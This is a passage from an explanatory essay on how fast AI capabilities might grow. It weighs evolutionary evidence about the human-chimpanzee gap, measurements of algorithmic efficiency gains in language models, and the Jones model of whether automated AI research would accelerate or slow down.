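generations to do so, where $N$ is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6 per cent and the spread takes 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the probability falls to 0.6 per cent and the spread takes 8,750 generations. If the advantage from each improvement had fallen sharply, most improvements would never have spread at all. There were only a few hundred thousand generations in which to make a human.

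This is a decent argument that fitness returns per mutation didn't collapse. It has the same weakness as the argument from brain growth, because mutations could keep adding as much to fitness while adding less and less to ability.

Yudkowsky applies the fossil record to AI by imagining that engineers take eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*, a human ancestor of nearly 2 million years ago. He would be astonished if they then needed another ninety years to reach modern human level, since evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. But he acknowledges that engineers might find the early steps much easier than evolution did and the last steps only slightly easier, and the fossils can't rule this out.

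### What natural selection rewarded

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the most influential reply to the chimpanzee argument in 2018. He argued that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for doing science, designing technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all of these, but the changes did not spread because they did little to benefit an individual chimpanzee. Once our ancestors lived in conditions that rewarded these skills, he argued, progress could be very fast. Richard Ngo quotes and criticises this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

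Horse breeders who had selected only for coat colour for centuries would see something similar if they switched to speed. The first few generations might get much faster because the easy gains were still available. This wouldn't show that returns to breeding are always steep, or that they become steep at a particular speed. AI developers have wanted useful systems all along, so Christiano expects them to take the easy gains as they appear and usefulness to rise more smoothly.

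Ngo doubts that culture could have been useful for so long without natural selection favouring it. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so one animal with a slight talent for it might gain nothing, but many animals have evolved other cooperative behaviour despite the same difficulty, often beginning with close relatives. Perhaps culture was of little use to an ape that copied others poorly.

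Ngo discusses research suggesting that the value of culture depends sharply on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 learners, counting the one who gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through 20, and at 99 per cent through 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore make a large difference to how much a group knows. If this explains the human leap, usefulness did rise steeply with ability, even though natural selection was acting on it.

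Ngo also questions whether AI developers will do better than evolution. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI, for years after an influential book criticised an early version. Developers also don't design most of what happens inside a neural network. They train it on something measurable, such as predicting text, and hope that it develops broader skills. Ngo gave what he called very rough estimates of a 50 per cent chance that simple changes could make animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI.

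A commenter on the essay objected that Christiano's reply doesn't require developers to be clever. The commenter argued that even a clumsy search should produce fairly steady gains if people keep judging the results by their usefulness. This seems right for gains that come in small pieces, but the argument doesn't apply if several pieces are worthless until they are all in place.

In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he thought human evolution still showed that a small change in design can sometimes add a lot of capability ("move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side"). His evidence was that brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be capable of nuclear physics, with few genetic changes from an ape.

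This shows that such a change is possible, but AI developers may not encounter one near human level, or may already have passed it. Language models became useful well before they could match people at most intellectual work, which is closer to what Christiano expected. A new brain-like design could still behave differently.

### Accumulated knowledge

Another explanation, whose best-known defender is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, is that human achievements are mostly due to culture. Humans with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. The knowledge needed to build a power station accumulated over many generations. Herrmann and colleagues write that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills.

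Hanson made a similar argument against Yudkowsky in their 2011 debate. He said that employees are useful largely because they have learned a particular job from others and from practice, so it is unclear how much of their value comes from general thinking ability. Yudkowsky replied that a firm first needs very smart people whom it can teach.

If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the gap greatly exaggerates the return to better brains. The gain from culture may also be possible only once. A species that starts accumulating knowledge pulls far ahead of every species that can't, but an AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge already. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues from the role of cultural transmission that the human case gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capability. Most of what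 other animals learn is lost when they die. Humans escaped this limit when they began passing on what they learned, but AI training never had it.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report anticipates the one-time argument and offers several replies. He argues that knowledge and intelligence work together, so even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Humans may also be only slightly past the threshold. They communicate slowly, by talking and writing, and every child has to start again, while an AI could copy a complete skill to thousands of others. However, the first small amount of accumulation might bring most of the benefit, and perfecting it might add little. Yudkowsky doubts this because the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did, although writing and speech came much earlier and had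 less to build on.

The details of the cultural story are also uncertain. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, objects that his account is misleading about evolutionary history. Some apes pass on behaviour to one another, so culture did not begin with humans, but we still need to explain why it accumulated in only one species. Holekamp and Miikkulainen argue that the cultural hypothesis is of limited use as a theory of general intelligence, because a good theory should cover every species that has general intelligence.

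### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann and colleagues designed an experiment to separate general intelligence from the skills needed for culture. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should do better at every kind of task. If humans are specialised for learning from others, children at some age should be ahead of apes in social tasks but not in tasks about objects.

They tested 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school, along with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries and a care centre. Each attempted 16 tasks over several days, for a total of three to five hours. In most tasks, an experimenter sat at a table behind a window or mesh, and the child or ape chose among hidden rewards. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks covered learning by watching, communication and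 understanding what others see or intend.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following a reward as its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward from its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
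| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Recognising what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children and chimpanzees scored about the same on the physical tasks but very differently on the social ones. A later analysis, *The Structure of Individual Differences*, examined which abilities were correlated within each species. Apart from spatial ability, the chimpanzees' scores reflected one factor, while the children's reflected two. This is some further evidence that young children have a distinct set of skills, not just more of the skills chimpanzees have.

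One task, learning by watching, accounts for about two thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees in the overall social score. The task has only three trials, but it makes up one of the three scales that are averaged to give that score. Children still score about 20 percentage points higher than chimpanzees on the remaining social tasks.

Children were also better at some physical tasks, such as using a noise to infer where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a much broader improvement than a talent for imitation.

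The subjects' ages are a more serious problem for the argument about AI. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children were far from adult. Wobber (2014) notes that humans and other apes are more alike in abilities that appear in the first months of life than in later ones. The experiment is good evidence that social learning gives humans an early advantage, but it can't show that an adult human without culture would reason about objects as a chimpanzee does.

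The tests may not be sensitive enough to detect differences in general intelligence either. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than an ape's, and got results largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens also did about as well as great apes in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Given these results, it isn't very surprising that chimpanzees do about as well as toddlers.

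### Differences among living people

Living people differ in brain size and ability but share a species and, often, a culture. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, a test score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 15 points. The psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies in 2015 and found a lower correlation of 0.24.

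The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent of the average. If brain size and IQ have a correlation of 0.3, a person with a brain 10 per cent larger than average would be expected to score about 4.5 points above average. If that pattern continued, doubling brain size would add around 30 points. Nobody can check this, because no healthy people have brains twice the normal size. The correlation may also partly reflect childhood nutrition and disease, which can affect both the brain and test scores.

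Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.3 means that brain size accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in scores. The rest could come from differences in how brains are wired, but also from education, health, motivation and errors in the tests. Brain size is a feature of hardware, but one can't assume that all the remaining variation comes from differences in algorithms.

Scientific output varies much more than brain size does. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more than twice as scientifically productive as the average person, although his brain was apparently nowhere near twice the size. Measured ability matters even among very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed American children who scored in the top 1 per cent on mathematics tests at about 13, and found that those near the top of this group were several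 times as likely as those near the bottom to publish in science or hold patents as adults.

Some of this difference is probably due to opportunity. A high score at 13 can lead to better schools, better colleagues and more time for research. In science, the winner also gets most of the credit. Differences between people come from many genes with tiny effects and from everything they have learned. Replacing an AI system's training method is a different kind of change, and its effect could be far larger or far smaller.

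Proponents of steep returns think this strengthens their case. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a financial firm would fall in the rankings if its staff were replaced by people 30 IQ points lower. He argued that if such a small mental difference matters that much, changing the machinery of the mind should matter much more. Hanson replied that general intelligence is a statistical pattern in which people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. That pattern could arise because people who are clever in different ways tend to marry each other, so it doesn't show that a mind has one central component that an engineer could improve.

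Yudkowsky then asked why one species had become good at so many things, instead of twenty species each becoming good at something different. Hanson agreed that something had changed with humans, but saw no reason to conclude that rearranging the architecture could produce minds billions of times smarter.

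## Whether algorithms improve in large jumps or small steps

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about rearranging the architecture of a mind is partly about how AI progresses. If ability comes from thousands of small improvements, no single one adds much and returns should change slowly. But if an important idea is still missing, research might bring modest gains for years and then a very large one when somebody finds that idea. Returns would be steep at that point, which might or might not be near human level.

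### A missing insight

In a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. He thought developers who found the right one would see their AI improve at many things at once. Hanson, with Engelbart's team in mind, doubted that any single insight could bring such broad improvement.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that an insight of this kind is still missing. He expects that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different, "brain-like" design eventually will, using surprisingly little compute. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less a single learning algorithm, built from about 100 million similar units that start out with random settings. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, so they can't be extremely complicated.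 Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories of how it works, but nobody can turn any of them into a program that does what a cortex does. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found.

Byrnes also thinks that once the new design does anything impressive that language models can't, it will take between zero and thirty person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, by his reading, puts the equivalent gap at millions of person-years. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn almost everything from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes little more.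 The AI wouldn't need to improve itself to reach superintelligence, since its human developers would already be nearly finished.

Christiano expects developers to take easy gains as they appear, which counts against this story. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he gives wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as examples. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that the proof might still be elegant, since many proofs that took a great deal of work to find look simple in hindsight. Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the new design, but only in the way that earlier tools such as Google have.

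Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that developers would have a weaker version of the new design before they had a good one. The early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would spread out the gains. Greenblatt added that language models have a simple core too. Someone could explain most of it in 30 pages, but today's models still took many years of research. He estimated that a Go program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

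Byrnes answers that a weaker version may well exist, but nobody will find it impressive until the work is almost done. A commenter supports this with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine through a long series of cruder ones, but someone who copies its parts one by one may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. The same could happen to researchers copying the brain, but this is a guess about the order in which they will understand its parts. Byrnes's case that an undiscovered algorithm exists is much stronger than his case that the last part of the work would take thirty person-years.

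"New paradigm" can mean very different amounts of novelty. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models, including neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. A future design could depart from language models at any of these points. Most of the existing know-how would carry over if the design shared everything up to the transformer, but much more would have to change if it shared only the neural network.

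### How to measure algorithmic progress

The standard method is to fix a level of performance and track the least training compute that reaches it. If a result takes $10^{21}$ operations in one year and a quarter of that two years later, training efficiency has doubled each year. A large jump would appear as a sudden drop in the compute needed.

Katja Grace's 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, covered chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, machine learning, and logic and scheduling problems. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed about 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, fairly smoothly. Programs for solving logic puzzles had improved by an average of 5 to 15 per cent a year in competitions, but their gains on particular kinds of puzzle were very uneven,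 so smooth overall progress can be the sum of many jumps.

The most widely used figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, training becomes nearly three times as efficient each year. The figure covers pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that assumes efficiency grows smoothly and exponentially, and is the same for every lab at any given time, so their result can't show whether progress came in large jumps or small steps.

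In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes the weaknesses of this work. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for the 2024 estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that differences between labs could make the true rate as much as nine times slower. A simpler method draws a line through models that reached the same score at different times, but there are so few of them that one pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, a pace that would raise efficiency 244-million-fold in a year.

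Estimates for the whole development process also include post-training, in which developers teach a finished text predictor to follow instructions and reason. Cunningham and colleagues list two such estimates: 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill and colleagues, and tenfold a year from Ho's essay. Ho's figure is rough, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Labs publish so little about post-training compute that even these estimates rest mostly on pretraining.

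Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds many changes that improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes finds one that improves it by a factor of 2, and occasionally finds one that improves it by a factor of 10. He guessed that together these improved efficiency about fourfold a year. In the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that some of this gain is double counted. Suppose a lab uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40 per cent because of the extra traffic between them, and then returns to 60 per cent through clever programming. The lab may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips in full would count the same improvement twice by adding that gain.

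### Taking a language model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes produced the gains. They used ablation, replacing one part of a modern system with an older version and measuring how much more compute the system then needed. Their test model was a tiny transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

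Most of the savings were small. A better way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, a better activation function (the step that transforms signals inside the network) saved 1.17, and moving the point at which the network rescales its signals saved 1.87. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the training steps made less than 5 per cent difference. But these savings didn't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts together to their 2017 forms, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one, not the 3.55 times the separate results implied. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than an original Model T. Testing parts one at a time would therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

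The comparison with older designs gave a larger gain. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. At small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only some of their parts for each word brings the total gain to about 76-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain over roughly a decade.

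To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For both designs, the error $L$ in predicting text falls with training compute $C$ according to

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where 1.9 is the error that no model could remove and $A$ is a constant for each design. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer makes better use of extra compute. Setting the two errors equal, one finds that the factor by which the transformer saves compute grows as

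$$C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28},$$

where $C$ is now the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the saving.

The effects of another change depended on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that developers should increase training text about as fast as model size. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones.

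Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for a 2023 training run. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else they include by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total when measured in doublings. Cunningham and colleagues give the resulting rate of improvement at the frontier as 2.5-fold a year, although the latest version of the study gives 2.1.

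This is a long extrapolation, since the training runs used less than $10^{18}$ operations. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485 to nearly 36,000. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

The study probably missed some small improvements too. Its total is 6.5 times lower than Ho and colleagues' total. If small improvements accounted for all of that difference, the share of the two large changes would fall from 88 to about 72 per cent, which is still a large majority.

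### If compute stops growing

Suppose a lab had adopted transformers in 2018 and then made them larger every year without changing the algorithm. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs would have kept rising, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Someone measuring progress from the LSTM baseline would have seen steady algorithmic gains even though nobody was making new discoveries.

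The measured rate of improvement can depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The factor of two may be wrong, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that found savings of 7 to 20 times, growing with compute.

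If training compute stopped growing, labs would lose both the extra hardware and this growing benefit from old ideas, and only new ideas would make training more efficient. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates that training efficiency at a constant $10^{18}$ operations rose 155-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. Forethought notes that almost all of the gain at this scale still comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

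The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, gives a better idea of what small steps can do when compute is kept low. Contestants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible, using the same eight chips and the same data. Most records beat the previous one by a modest factor. Gundlach calculates that, measured from 2019, the improvements come to about 1.61-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold in total. Some of the tricks work only at that size, and contestants optimise for the test. But ordinary refinements still produced nearly five doublings, so algorithms could still improve without big discoveries.

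Limited compute could also make new ideas harder to find. An improvement that helps mainly in large training runs looks unremarkable in a small test, and some ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones. A lab without enough compute for large experiments might discard an idea as important as the transformer.

Forethought points out that this reasoning can also lead to the opposite conclusion. A lab with a fixed but enormous stock of chips may be able to find many new algorithms that only work at that scale. Past progress at $10^{18}$ operations would then be a poor guide to future progress at $10^{27}$. This is possible, but it is speculation about algorithms nobody has found, while the loss of growing returns from known algorithms follows directly from the measurements. The growth rates also matter because researchers use them to calculate $r$, the returns to software research.

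### Better data

Ho's estimate of tenfold a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. In his essay, Ho finds this puzzling because the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. He thinks much of the improvement came from data. Companies once trained on barely filtered web pages, and now they select, rewrite and generate text for the tasks they care about. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so it overstates the saving for a lab that has to train both.

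Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea experimentally. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Updating only the data from 2019 to 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, and updating only the recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Updating both made it about 15 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, which is well short of the 44 times expected if the two separate gains multiplied.

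Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for large models, which can absorb mediocre text and need a lot of it. They also note that many new designs were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit small experiments can't show. Gundlach doubts that the text itself improved so much. GPT-2's developers trained it on a small collection of text, repeated perhaps ten times or more, and using more text once would have saved a good deal of compute. He suspects data quality alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4.

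| Source | What it covers | Gain in training efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small scale | About 1.5 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data, small scale | 1.57 |
| Gundlach | Speedrun, fixed model size and data | 1.61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, as compute grew | About 3 |
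| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process, as compute grew | 3.5 |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Whole process, as compute grew | About 10 |

The small-scale estimates are very close, although they cover different years and improvements. The higher estimates come from models whose compute was growing, and some also include post-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that disagreement over this rate is the largest source of uncertainty about whether better software alone could sustain an acceleration.

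Estimates vary widely even for a single well-known case. The programmer Andrej Karpathy can now match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines sixfold cheaper hardware, eightfold better data, fivefold better learning algorithms and a factor of 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips. Software and data together would then account for 100-fold. Gundlach estimates about 300-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues 700-fold. They don't all use the same test for matching GPT-2, which probably explains some of the difference.

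Finished models have become cheaper to run as well. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the price of reaching a given benchmark score. They used only open models, to exclude price cuts caused by competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Byrnes quotes the remaining gain as about threefold a year. He attributes most of it to distillation, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones improve whenever the larger ones do. If he is right, running costs would fall more slowly once the largest models stopped improving.

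### Jumps in the record

The transformer was a large jump in method. Its 352-fold saving in compute is about eight and a half doublings of effective compute, close to the nine that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the gain was modest in small models and grew over several years as labs built larger ones, so the best models improved much more smoothly than the list of discoveries would suggest. Step-by-step reasoning may be another jump. Ho and a co-author estimated that it improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although reasoning models cost far more to run.

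A similar discovery today could have a more sudden effect. In 2017 nobody had the chips for a very large transformer, and it took years to build them. The data centres now exist. If someone found a design that was much better at large scale, a lab could spend some months getting it to work and then get most of the benefit in its next big training run.

The record is far too short to show how often such jumps happen. It contains one change of architecture on that scale in eleven years, which, if such changes come at random, is compatible with an average wait of anything from two years to several centuries. It also covers only improvements in training neural networks to predict text, and Byrnes expects the new design to come from outside that tradition. So past progress can't rule out another jump or show whether it would come near human level.

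The history of language models offers some evidence about how much work follows a discovery. Byrnes thinks it supports his view, because he credits improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer with less than a factor of ten. On this reading, developers got close to the best possible version quickly. But his factor of ten leaves out better data, longer inputs and post-training, which took thousands of people many years and turned a text predictor into a useful assistant. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need little of this, since it would learn for itself. His estimate of thirty person-years depends on that expectation, which no one has tested on an existing system.

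## When AI that improves AI speeds up and when it slows down

Human researchers produced most of the algorithmic progress measured so far. If AI systems took over their work, every improvement in efficiency would also enlarge the workforce, because a lab could run more copies of its AI on the same chips. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the next one may take more work to find. Most attempts to calculate which effect would be stronger start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy.

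### The Jones model

The equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology, $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it improves, and $L$ is the amount of research labour. In models of AI, $A$ usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. The constant $\delta$, the productivity of a researcher, affects how long progress takes, but whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the two exponents.

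The exponent $\lambda$ describes how the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers working at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice $\lambda$ is below 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes". If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the pace requires four times as many researchers.

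The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder ideas become to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Every time $A$ doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of $2^{\beta}$ unless research labour increases. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same. If the first doubling takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years. AI labs can make some easy gains only once. Tadepalli's example is removing duplicated text from the web pages they train on.

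In this model, growth always slows down if the workforce is fixed. Economies have avoided this by training more researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes in the model's favour that it explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

For growth to stay constant, the extra labour must exactly cancel the extra difficulty. This means that $\lambda$ times the growth rate of $L$ equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of $A$, so

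$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } L}.$$

$r$ is usually defined as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. When a field's workforce has grown exponentially for a long time, cumulative research doubles as often as the workforce does, so $r$ equals the workforce's doubling time divided by the doubling time of efficiency. If the workforce doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, $r$ is 2.

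### When AI does all the research

Ord writes the labour supplied by AI as $L = CA$, where $C$ is the compute a lab devotes to research and $A$ is the efficiency with which that compute runs AI researchers. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta},$$

and dividing by $A$ gives a growth rate of

$$\delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If the lab's compute is fixed, only $A$ changes. The growth rate rises with $A$ when $\lambda > \beta$, or equivalently when $r > 1$. It stays constant when $r = 1$ and falls when $r < 1$.

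The same result follows without calculus. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which multiplies the pace of research by $2^{\lambda}$. But ideas also become harder to find, and this divides the pace by $2^{\beta}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary lab that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the lab can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows down because the work triples each time the workforce doubles. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Ideas are still getting harder to find,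 but the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed. In this model $\lambda$ is 1, and $r$ is about 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

Something like this loop may have operated before. Ord describes a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over a million years, the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, more people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. The growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, although technology has kept improving, because people now tend to have fewer children as they get richer. A lab could similarly break the AI version of the loop by using its more efficient software to serve customers instead of running more AI researchers.

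### A worked example

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly progress might accelerate after AI has taken over all AI research. It uses $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). This makes $r$ about 1.39. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency.

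The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The first four take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, $A$ has to double

$$\frac{\log_2 10}{0.39} \approx 8.5$$

times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the time they take:

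$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

At that point software is 512 times as efficient as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Exchanging the two exponents makes $\lambda$ 1.01, $\beta$ 1.40 and $r$ 0.72. Each doubling then takes 1.31 times as long as the one before, and the first four take 4.5, 5.9, 7.7 and 10.1 months. After 17 months the AI researchers are still working on the third doubling. They finish the ninth after twelve and a half years, by which time progress is less than a tenth as fast as when they started.

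A value of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is odd, because Jones assumed it could not exceed 1. It means doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. This is possible, since researchers learn from each other, but it could easily be an artefact of rough data. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology has no natural unit, so data determine ratios such as $r$ more directly than the separate exponents.

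$r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on $\beta$. The growth rate rises as $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and $\lambda-\beta = \beta(r-1)$. If $r$ is still 1.39 but $\lambda$ is 1, then $\beta$ is 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17.

The length of the first doubling matters even more, because every later time is proportional to it. Chan and colleagues base it on today's pace, but the first doubling after full automation might be much shorter. They estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current systems. If the first doubling took one month, as Forethought supposes for illustration, the 17 months would fall to less than four. If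 it took eight months, the older estimate for language models, they would rise to about 30.

A fast start can produce large gains even if progress is slowing. Forethought considers an $r$ of 0.7 with a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises 32-fold in about 300 days. That is more than the recent 12- to 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which includes new chips. Progress would be slower in later years, but the first year could still be the fastest in AI's history.

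### Infinity in finite time

When $r$ is above 1, the model predicts that $A$ becomes infinite by a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple version of this in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the research. After the first doubling the AI thinks twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

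$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

The sum never passes four because each term covers exactly half of the remaining time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within four years, and the speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth.

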